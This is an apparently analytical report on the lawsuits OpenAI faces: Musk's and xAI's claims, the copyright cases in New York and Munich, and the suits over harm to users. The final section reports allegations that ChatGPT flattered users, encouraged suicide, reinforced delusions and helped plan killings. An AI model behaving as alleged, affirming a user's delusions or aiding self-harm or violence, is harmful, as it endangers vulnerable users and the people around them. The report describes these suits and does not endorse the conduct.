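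He might also argue that the limitation period should have paused while his first lawsuit was pending, which courts sometimes allow when a plaintiff pursues the same complaint elsewhere. That lawsuit, in state court, lasted a little over three months, from the end of February 2024 to June. Subtracting that time would move the cut-off for the main claim from August 2021 to about April 2021, still well after his September 2020 post saying Microsoft had captured OpenAI. He would also have to explain why he dropped the state case.

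Objections to the rulings on evidence look weaker. Before the trial, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on more than a dozen disputes over what the jury could hear, but Musk would have to show that a wrong ruling affected the finding on timing. The judge excluded most evidence on AI safety, for example, but that evidence had little to do with when Musk learned of his claims.

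### What a reversal would lead to

If Musk won his appeal, the Ninth Circuit would most likely send the case back to the trial court in Oakland without deciding whether OpenAI had breached a trust. Musk would then have to prove everything the jury never reached, and OpenAI could still use the defences the jury did not consider. The claim against Microsoft would probably return too.

The judge would consider the remedies Musk requested in April only if he won that second round, and reaching that point would take years. A Ninth Circuit appeal often lasts more than a year, so even one filed in June 2026 might not be decided before OpenAI's planned listing in the first half of 2027. The public would probably own shares in the company by the time a judge considered remedies. That would make undoing the transaction more damaging but also less likely, because courts hesitate to do so once many innocent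 people have relied on it. A judge who found a breach at that stage would have good reason to order a payment to the foundation instead.

### Which claims survived the verdict

The judge dismissed every claim that was on trial, but the antitrust claims were not part of that trial and remained open. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported on 18 May that both sides were turning to a possible second phase on antitrust. Michigan Public's headline that day incorrectly said that the jury had dismissed all claims.

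The remaining claims had been on hold for more than a year. *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers put them off indefinitely when she set the early trial date in April 2025. Confusion about their status may date back to that March, when Fortune (2025) reported that she had completely dismissed three of Musk's four claims, including one about antitrust. She had only refused to block OpenAI's conversion on those grounds before a trial, which did not end the claims.

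"Second phase" has also had two meanings. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026) used it for the remedies hearing on the charity claims, which the verdict cut short. The other meaning is an antitrust phase, which would be a new proceeding with different evidence.

Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that by July Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims. They doubted that he would get far, given the judge's scepticism and the defence Microsoft had presented at the trial.

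### The antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft

Musk added these claims in November 2024, when xAI joined the case. He accused OpenAI of trying to corner the market for generative AI, according to Insurance Journal (2024). According to Candid.Technology, he alleged that OpenAI had made investors promise not to fund its rivals. He also alleged that it had exchanged commercially sensitive information with Microsoft, in a "de facto merger" that kept competitors such as xAI away from Microsoft's computing infrastructure. Musk also objected to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman having held roles at both OpenAI and Microsoft. US law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies.

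The allegation about investors is probably the most serious, if true. An AI company needs enormous amounts of capital, so an agreement among large investors to avoid OpenAI's rivals could do real damage. In a sworn declaration in February 2025, Altman denied ever telling investors that backing xAI would shut them out of OpenAI, according to Law360. A month later, Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence of a ban. But she was deciding whether to grant an emergency order, before Musk's lawyers had been able to demand all of OpenAI's documents, which might contain more evidence.

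Later events have weakened the "de facto merger" allegation. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk's lawyers wrote that OpenAI was "fast becoming a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft". Five months later, the restructuring left Microsoft with a minority stake, and OpenAI has since made large commitments to other computing suppliers. Musk could still seek damages for the earlier period, but he would now find it harder to justify an order breaking up the partnership.

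Law360 lists a "statement of interest" from the United States among the briefs on Musk's request to block the conversion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which enforce antitrust law, filed it in January 2025 to explain how they read the law, including the rules on overlapping directors. They took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true. The statement gave his legal theory some credibility, but it was not evidence that OpenAI had done anything wrong, and he did not get the order he wanted.

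Much of the trial testimony hurts Musk's antitrust case. Swift notes that witnesses spent a lot of time describing how fiercely AI companies compete, and that Gonzalez Rogers said she had learned that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Most antitrust claims require a plaintiff to show harm to competition as well as to its own business. Harm to competition has become harder to argue since the trial, because Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026.

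The testimony doesn't settle the matter, however, because nobody at the trial had to define a market or measure anyone's share of it, and some agreements to boycott a rival are illegal even in a competitive industry. But xAI would still have to show that it lost something. Investors have since put more than $85 billion into SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so a jury might doubt that OpenAI had deprived xAI of funding.

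If the claims succeeded, xAI could recover three times its losses under federal antitrust law. The judge could also restrict OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft or its investors. Those restrictions matter more to a listing than the damages do, because OpenAI depends on both Microsoft and its investors. But neither remedy would put the ownership of OpenAI's shares in doubt.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

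OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It accused him of a "years-long harassment campaign", according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. The main example was his February 2025 offer to buy the charity's assets for $97.4 billion, which OpenAI rejected. OpenAI says the offer was a sham meant to make it harder for the company to raise money.

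Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out OpenAI's counterclaims in August 2025, as Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported. In the same order, she dismissed three of Musk's claims for good, including two under a federal racketeering law. The counterclaims were due to be tried alongside Musk's claims, but the eight questions put to the jury in May did not cover them. It is unclear whether OpenAI still intends to pursue them.

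OpenAI would have to prove that the offer was insincere and that it did some harm. The harm may be difficult to show, because OpenAI completed its restructuring within about eight months of the bid and later raised $122 billion in a single round. Musk's offer was low compared with the $130 billion that the foundation's stake was worth when the restructuring closed. That may help OpenAI argue that he never meant it, but the offer was not so low that a jury would have to agree.

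OpenAI's counterclaims could win it damages or an order limiting Musk's conduct, and losing them would cost it little beyond legal fees. They therefore pose almost no direct risk to a listing, though they would give Musk's lawyers another reason to question OpenAI's executives under oath. OpenAI might be willing to drop them to end the Oakland case.

### xAI's trade-secret suit

xAI sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2025, accusing it of taking confidential information from departing xAI employees. The dispute centred on Xuechen Li, an engineer whom OpenAI had tried to recruit. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the suit in February 2026 but gave xAI three weeks to improve it. xAI asked instead for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused on 9 March, saying it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against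 OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

On 15 June Lin dismissed the revised complaint too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former staff. Many disputes over recruitment depend on what the new employer knew. An engineer who copies files before leaving may have broken the law, but the new employer is generally liable only if it knew, or should have known, that it was acquiring or using stolen secrets.

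Lin decided that the facts alleged in xAI's complaint, even if assumed to be true, did not add up to a valid claim. This was xAI's second attempt, and she ruled that another revision would be "futile." She dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again, as Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* reported. The case ended before xAI had to prove its claims, although some coverage described it as having failed to "prove" them.

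xAI has appealed this one. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported its notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 13 July, two days before the usual deadline. In one respect xAI is better placed than Musk is on the charity claims, because appeals judges review this kind of dismissal afresh, without deferring to the trial judge. But they will look at the same complaint, and xAI has already had two chances to describe what OpenAI took and how.

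xAI's suit poses little risk to a listing for now. A successful appeal would only return it to its early stages, where xAI could demand documents from OpenAI. xAI might eventually win damages or an order barring OpenAI from using particular secrets. Such an order could be disruptive if the secrets had gone into a major product, but Lin found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI used any.

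### The Texas case over ChatGPT on the iPhone

X Corp., Musk's social media company, and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas on 25 August 2025. In their 61-page complaint, they accused the two companies of working together to thwart competition in AI (Liedtke, 2025, *Musk sues Apple and OpenAI*). Apple had built ChatGPT into Siri and other iPhone features. X and xAI argue that this made ChatGPT the default chatbot for iPhone owners, and that Apple favoured it in the App Store over rivals such as xAI's Grok.

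Apple and OpenAI replied that their deal was not exclusive, that iPhone owners could still use other chatbots through apps and browsers, and that Apple could lawfully choose a first partner. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case but cautioned that this was not a ruling on the merits, according to *Judge Lets Musk’s X/xAI Antitrust Case Against Apple and OpenAI Proceed*, an automated news summary from Particle.news. The defence is serious because antitrust plaintiffs usually find it harder to challenge a deal that leaves customers free to choose a competitor. Defaults still matter, though, because many people never change them.

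The case went on to the exchange of evidence, which has been uncomfortable for Musk too. In June 2026 a judge allowed OpenAI and Apple to seek emails from his Tesla and SpaceX accounts and refused to pause that process, as HNGN's *Judge Denies xAI Bid to Block Access to Musk Emails* (2026) reported.

Apple settled with xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, in mid-September 2026, but xAI continued its case against OpenAI. OpenAI asked urgently to see the confidential settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the claims against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. The judge ordered the parties to show him the agreement privately. He then refused OpenAI's request because the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. It is unclear when that case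 will go to trial.

Apple's exit may have left OpenAI worse off. In federal antitrust cases, each company that took part in an unlawful agreement is liable for all the harm the agreement caused, and a company that loses at trial cannot make the others pay a share. The court triples the damages and then subtracts whatever the others paid to settle. If a jury found that the Apple deal cost Musk's companies $1 billion, and Apple had paid them $200 million to settle, OpenAI would owe $2.8 billion, or about 0.2% of the $1.25 trillion valuation it sought in October.

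Pittman could also limit OpenAI's arrangement with Apple, though he would find it harder to change how the App Store treats Grok now that Apple is no longer a defendant. Investors would want to know how many of ChatGPT's users come through the iPhone, and OpenAI may have to tell them in its S-1. OpenAI says on its web page about Musk that courts have so far seen his "baseless lawsuits for what they are". The page lists the Oakland verdict, Lin's dismissal and a complaint that Brazil's competition regulator threw out in May, but omits the Texas case, which OpenAI has so far failed to get dismissed.

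## Copyright suits against OpenAI

In theory, copyright damages could cost OpenAI far more than Musk asked for. Newspapers and authors accuse it of copying millions of articles and books to build ChatGPT, and US law allows awards of up to $150,000 for each work. The plaintiffs are not trying to undo the restructuring, so a defeat would cost shareholders money without putting their ownership in doubt. OpenAI also can't count on the defence that beat Musk, which was that he sued too late. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the newspapers' claims over copying that took place more than three years before they sued.

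Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, is handling most of the American cases together. The New York Times sued in December 2023. The other main news plaintiffs are the publishers of the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers, the website owner Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and authors such as John Grisham and George R. R. Martin are suing over books. Microsoft is also a defendant. By late November 2026 there was no ruling on the main question, whether OpenAI's copying was fair use.

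### Downloading, training and answering

The authors object first to how OpenAI got their books. In autumn 2018 an employee downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that distributes pirated copies, and two colleagues later downloaded more, according to the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). The public version blacks out the totals, but the Guild puts them in the millions. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the books case, OpenAI agrees that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on LibGen books but says it used none of them for the later models in dispute.

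Training involves more copying. OpenAI collects text, cuts it into excerpts and has the model predict the next word of each. A program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the next guess. After millions of rounds, the model can write sentences. Many of the news articles came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of webpages. The newspapers object more specifically to OpenAI's use of a collection of 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI obtained the collection under a licence limited to non-commercial uses. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on it.

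The suits' third target is ChatGPT's answers. A model occasionally memorises a passage and repeats it word for word, and it can summarise a novel's plot on request. Since early 2023 ChatGPT has also been able to search the web and base an answer on what it finds, which lawyers in the case call "grounding". The newspapers say these search-based answers give readers what they used to visit news sites for.

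### The four factors of fair use

Fair use allows copying without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. The defendant has to prove fair use, and a judge weighs four factors. This table roughly assesses how those factors apply to OpenAI.

| Factor | Pirate downloads | Training | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Disputed: a step in training, or a way to avoid paying | Leans towards OpenAI | Depends on whether the answer replaces the original |
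| Nature of the work | Favours the authors, since most of the books are novels | Favours novelists more than newspapers, since nobody owns facts | Same as for training |
| Amount copied | Whole books | Whole works, though training may require it | Usually a few dozen words at most |
| Effect on the market | A lost sale for each book | Disputed, and probably decisive | Small for repeated passages, less clear for summaries |

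On the first factor, judges ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose. OpenAI argues that authors write books for people to read, while training extracts patterns of language. In June 2025 two federal judges in California agreed, in authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta, that training on books was highly transformative. The Guild replies that the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision made substitution the central question, and that OpenAI wanted its models to replace authors. It cites a 2025 post by Tarun Gogineni, who led OpenAI's work on writing quality. He described his "research mission" as having GPT models write the last two books of Martin's unfinished series.

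That post is embarrassing, but it proves less than the Guild suggests. Gogineni joined OpenAI in 2022, after it had trained GPT-3 on LibGen books, so his ambitions reveal little about why it copied them. The Guild's argument that the copying was unnecessary is harder to answer. The Guild says OpenAI and Microsoft admit they could have built a general-purpose model without the plaintiffs' books. OpenAI replies that a useful model needs hundreds of billions of words or more. Both claims can be true, so the dispute is about whether a company must justify copying each author's book or only copying books in bulk. The judge in the Anthropic case took the second view.

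### Competition from books that copy nothing

The two California judges disagreed about the fourth factor. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria reasoned that AI could flood the market with competing books and so discourage people from writing, even if no AI book copied anyone's sentences. Lawyers call this market dilution. Meta won because the authors had produced too little evidence of it. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup rejected the theory.

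The New York plaintiffs have tried to supply the missing evidence. The Guild cites research finding that books with substantial AI-written text have reached the top of Amazon's Kindle charts while sales of other books fell. The newspapers calculate that OpenAI's technology could produce a million 500-word articles for about $6,800. But in October 2026 Stein struck out a study on dilution, which the plaintiffs had stopped defending. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped pay for the study without disclosing it.

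OpenAI argues that copyright has never protected authors from competition by new, original works. It adds that the authors could not identify a single lost sale. In a second memorandum, filed in the news cases, it points out that the Times has record numbers of subscribers. An economist hired by OpenAI found that people who took up ChatGPT did not visit the newspapers' sites any less. This is good evidence against harm so far. But courts also consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and the Times's subscriber numbers don't show that.

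In February 2025, however, a Delaware judge rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal material to build an AI search engine, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* (2025). Ross's system did not generate text, so it is only loosely comparable to ChatGPT. An appeals court has since ruled in the case, and OpenAI argues that the decision does not apply to it.

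None of these decisions binds Stein, who must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York. The Times stresses this, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Both sides can cite Second Circuit rulings. The court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool, but in 2024 it refused to let the Internet Archive lend out free digital copies.

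### Why the downloads are OpenAI's weakest point

A court could find that OpenAI's training on books was lawful but that downloading them from LibGen was not, as happened to Anthropic. Judge Alsup wrote in that case that piracy of books a company could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company uses the copies for something lawful. Judge Chhabria disagreed and judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training.

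OpenAI says its case resembles Meta's. It says it downloaded books only to train two models, whereas Anthropic's documents described a permanent, general-purpose library. The Guild says OpenAI put the files to other uses and shared copies of books, but most of the details are withheld from the public version of its brief. If the judge finds a real dispute about those facts, a jury will have to settle it.

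Google's win in the lawsuit over its book scanning helps OpenAI here, because the Second Circuit considered the scanning and the search tool together. But Google scanned books that libraries had lent it, while OpenAI took copies from a site that the US government lists as a notorious market for piracy. A judge could easily distinguish the two cases on that ground.

### How often ChatGPT repeats what it has read

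OpenAI has strong evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces books and news articles word for word. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 instances of text from the authors' books and 24 from news articles. All but two of the book passages were 32 words or shorter. An expert for the authors needed more than 5.3 million prompts to extract his longest passage, 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 0.6% of the novel. The plaintiffs in the Google case lost even though they had recovered up to 16% of a book.

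OpenAI also takes steps to prevent copying. It removes duplicate passages from its training data, since a model is more likely to memorise text that appears often. It trains models to refuse requests for protected text, and a filter checks answers against passages known to be at risk of being copied.

These rates are tiny, but ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. The news figure works out to 1.2 instances per million conversations, so if each user had one conversation a week, ChatGPT would repeat about 1,400 passages a week. Few of them would be long enough to replace an article.

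Summaries of fiction are a bigger legal problem for OpenAI than summaries of news. In October 2025 Stein let the authors' claims over ChatGPT summaries go ahead, finding that one conveyed the "overall tone and feel" of Martin's work (IPWatchdog, *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, 2025). He had been less receptive to the newspapers' claims because a summary that shares only facts with an article does not infringe.

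OpenAI argues that publishers gave permission for its web searches by doing nothing to stop them. In March 2023 it explained how they could keep ChatGPT out with robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper waited almost a year to act. The argument covers only the period before a publisher blocked OpenAI. It also fits awkwardly with another ruling in OpenAI's favour. According to Sookman, Stein held in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that a company does not break the law against bypassing digital locks when it ignores robots.txt. If OpenAI won on both points, publishers without the file would have consented, but those with one still could not use that law against OpenAI for ignoring it.

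The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A ruling that adopted this view would protect OpenAI's past training but still force changes to ChatGPT.

### Where the New York cases stand

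OpenAI, Microsoft, the newspapers and the authors all asked Stein on 4 September 2026 to decide the main issues without a trial. The Justice Department had sided with OpenAI a few days earlier, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers. The newspapers asked the judge to give the government's view "little weight", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. More than 50 outside groups and individuals also offered briefs. OpenAI published extracts from 20 that supported it and none from its opponents.

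A complete decision before the end of 2026 is unlikely. Stein gave the newspapers until 25 November to seek judgment against OpenAI over grounding and other answers, and the last brief on that issue is due on 18 December. Axios expected him to rule within months on whether the case, or parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. A trial could fall close to OpenAI's listing, planned for the first half of that year, but no trial date has been reported.

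The authors want to represent everyone whose books OpenAI or Microsoft copied. In September OpenAI still described the class action as proposed, and there is no sign that Stein has certified a class, which would let the authors sue on behalf of other writers. All the main plaintiffs were still pursuing the case that month, and no settlement with OpenAI has come to light. New plaintiffs include USA Today, which sued in autumn 2026 with the same three claims that remain in the Times's suit, and two newspaper groups that have sued in Mississippi.

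OpenAI's account emphasises the claims that Stein has dismissed, some of them in August 2026, but the central claims remain. These include the claim over LibGen downloads, which he refused to strike out in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

### Deleted books and missing conversations

OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in the summer of 2022, a few months before it released ChatGPT. The Guild says OpenAI did so because of legal concerns and has never deleted any other training collection. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over their communications about the deletion, Law360 reported. OpenAI contested the order, and the authors asked Stein to uphold it.

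The deletion matters mainly because damages rise sharply if OpenAI knew it was breaking the law. Deleting files in 2022 is weak evidence of what employees believed in 2018, and a company may have good reasons to discard files its lawyers worry about. An alleged earlier name change looks worse. The Guild says OpenAI renamed two book collections from "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" to "Books1" and "Books2" when it published its research paper on GPT-3.

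In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in July, the newspapers also accuse OpenAI of failing to preserve ChatGPT's answers. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to find that the missing answers would have shown substantial copying. If he agreed, OpenAI would lose its best statistics, and the newspapers could prove their claims about ChatGPT's answers much more easily.

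OpenAI can partly answer this with the other records it had to produce. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to hand over 88 million more records from before it introduced its filter, along with parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The authors' side later searched 108 million conversations, presumably both sets together, and found only 31 instances of text from their books. That supports OpenAI's claim that copying is rare, unless the missing records were very different.

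OpenAI also denies an older accusation that it destroyed evidence in 2024. It says a change the Times had requested to a computer wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive. It also accuses the Times of deleting records of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

### Rulings in San Francisco and Munich

In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by anonymous programmers who had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website. The programmers lost the appeal because they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about the material fed into AI, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The ruling therefore does not establish that companies may train AI on other people's code.

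OpenAI lost a copyright case in Germany in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. A regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this was itself a form of copying, and that ChatGPT had infringed copyright again by repeating them. European law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers analysis of a text and not its lasting storage in a model. OpenAI had the right to appeal.

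The German ruling covers only nine songs, so it cannot lead to a large bill. Its reasoning is a greater threat because it contradicts OpenAI's argument in the New York court that its models do not store excerpts of their training data. German law also has no general fair use defence, so OpenAI could win in New York and still need licences in Europe.

### What OpenAI could owe

American copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which they can receive without proving their losses. A court awards $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. An owner gets one award per work, however many copies or models the defendant made. The owner must normally have registered the work before the infringement began.

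The table multiplies these amounts by several possible numbers of works. The 500,000 books are an assumption, based on roughly how many Anthropic's settlement covered. The number of Times issues is based on an assumed one newspaper a day from 1928 to 2024.

| Works counted | Number | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the authors' motion | 194 | $146,000 | $5.8 million | $29 million |
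| Daily issues of the Times | 35,000 | $26 million | $1.05 billion | $5.25 billion |
| Books in an assumed class | 500,000 | $375 million | $15 billion | $75 billion |
| News articles allegedly used in training | 6.3 million | $4.7 billion | $189 billion | $945 billion |
| All news articles in the case | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |

The largest figure is about 11 million times the smallest and exceeds the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in October. No court is likely to award close to that much. The minimums matter more, because a judge who found infringement would have little room to go below $750 a work. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) asks for "billions of dollars", and the Times could reach that total at $750 a work if each of its six million articles counted separately.

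Anthropic's settlement is a more realistic guide to the books case. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion after Alsup ruled against its pirated library. The deal covered around 500,000 works, according to The Epoch Times' *OpenAI must face copyright infringement* (2025). That is about $3,000 per work, four times the statutory minimum and a tenth of the ordinary maximum. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated files, but the settlement left out duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration. The list of works in OpenAI's case could shrink in the same way.

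A similar settlement would barely affect a listing. It would cost OpenAI 0.12% of the valuation it sought, or about ten days of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The same $3,000 for each of the 6.3 million articles would come to $18.9 billion, although publishers would struggle to justify asking as much for a short news item as for a book.

Five rulings would narrow the range:

- **Fair use in training.** A win for OpenAI would remove most of the exposure in the news cases. The LibGen claim could survive.
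- **Articles or issues.** The law treats a compilation as one work. If a whole newspaper counts once, the minimum for the Times falls from about $4.5 billion to $26 million.
- **Ownership and registration.** OpenAI disputes both for millions of articles. It also says the newspapers have no evidence that it used about 4.5 million of the 10.8 million in training.
- **Class certification.** Without a class, the books case concerns about 200 titles.
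- **Wilfulness.** A finding that OpenAI knew it was infringing would multiply the maximum award by five.

The newspapers also accuse OpenAI of stripping authors' names and copyright notices from articles before training, which could add statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation to the total. OpenAI replies that its software lost some notices while extracting readable text from webpages. This is a good defence because the law requires the removal to be intentional.

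Until Stein rules, OpenAI could reasonably tell investors in its S-1 that it cannot estimate the loss. A defeat would also raise its future costs, because publishers could charge more for licences. OpenAI already buys permission through partnerships with more than 20 publications, but the price partly reflects the chance that it doesn't need permission.

### An order to change a product

Cameo, a service that sells personalised videos from celebrities, brought a trademark suit against OpenAI over features that OpenAI had called "Cameo" in its video generator, Sora. Judge Eumi Lee found that Cameo would probably win and barred OpenAI from using the label while the case continued. OpenAI gave notice of an appeal on 11 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026). The outcome of the appeal is unclear.

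An order over training data would be much harder to obey than an order to rename a feature, which a company can do in days. OpenAI cannot simply remove one newspaper's articles from a finished model and might have to train a new one. Copyright law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York cases cover seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, all of which OpenAI had released by 2024. Losing those would be a nuisance, but an order covering its current models could interrupt the sales that a listing depends on.

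## Lawsuits and investigations over harm to users and safety

In August 2025, one family was suing OpenAI over a death. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits over harm to users and other people, and suits by nine American states. No verdict against it is known in any of these cases. The families mainly want money, probably in amounts that are small compared with the company's value. The states are a bigger worry for anyone buying its shares, because they can seek a penalty for each violation and ask judges to decide who may use ChatGPT and which models OpenAI may build.

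### The private suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents say it helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in them. They sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. In its answer three months later, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use.

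Seven more suits followed in early November 2025. In one, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). George Mason University (2026) describes all seven as suicide cases, but court papers show only four deaths. The other three plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves.

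The lawyers in these seven cases also brought the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company, Character.AI, in October 2024. They object to ChatGPT's design more than to any single answer. In the petition accompanying San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they criticise its memory for storing intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, and its "sycophancy", or tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels. They argue that these features make people dependent on the chatbot and that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing or warnings.

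Other suits concern people killed by ChatGPT users. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate sued in state court. About three weeks later, Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A judge let the federal suit continue in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

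The range of alleged harms kept widening in autumn 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the November 2025 cases, announced new suits that October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and drew up a plan to murder him.

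| Suit | Court | Main allegation | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine and 11 others | California state court | ChatGPT encouraged suicide, delusions or violence | Judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026 |
| Soelberg's estate | Federal court | ChatGPT fed his paranoia before the murder-suicide | Judge let it continue in April 2026 |
| Widow of a Florida State University shooting victim | Federal court in Florida | ChatGPT helped the gunman plan | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss it |
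| Florida | Florida state court | OpenAI hid ChatGPT's dangers and sold a defective product | State asked for a temporary injunction in September 2026 |
| Eight other states | Their own state courts | OpenAI misled consumers about safety and misused children's data | States filed on 14 October 2026 |

### Twelve cases before one judge

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 of the California suits so one judge could handle the evidence and legal questions they share. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. The plaintiffs had listed another case on a spreadsheet, but Murphy left it out because he had seen no proof of proper notice.

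OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the executor of Adams's estate opposed it. They had reason to object, because Murphy's order paused every case and barred further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. The pause also helps explain why there are so few rulings on the main legal questions. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organising the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

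National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats coordination as the point at which scattered complaints became large-scale product litigation. Coordination makes the suits cheaper to bring because plaintiffs can share experts and documents. But judges coordinate cases because they are similar, so the coordination order doesn't indicate whether the plaintiffs will win.

### Is a chatbot a product?

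Someone injured by a product can usually rely on strict liability, which requires proof that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. Courts seldom apply this rule to services or ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a product claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, reasoning that the information in a book is not a product.

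ChatGPT resembles a product such as a car in that one company designs it and distributes it to the public, but what reaches the user is text. The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot counts as a product comes from the Character.AI case. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother pursue product claims over the app's design, though not over the ideas its characters expressed. Conway was deciding only whether the case could go forward, the parties later settled, and her view does not bind California's courts. A Politico writer cited by George Mason University called the opinion AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", which is too strong for a ruling with those limits.

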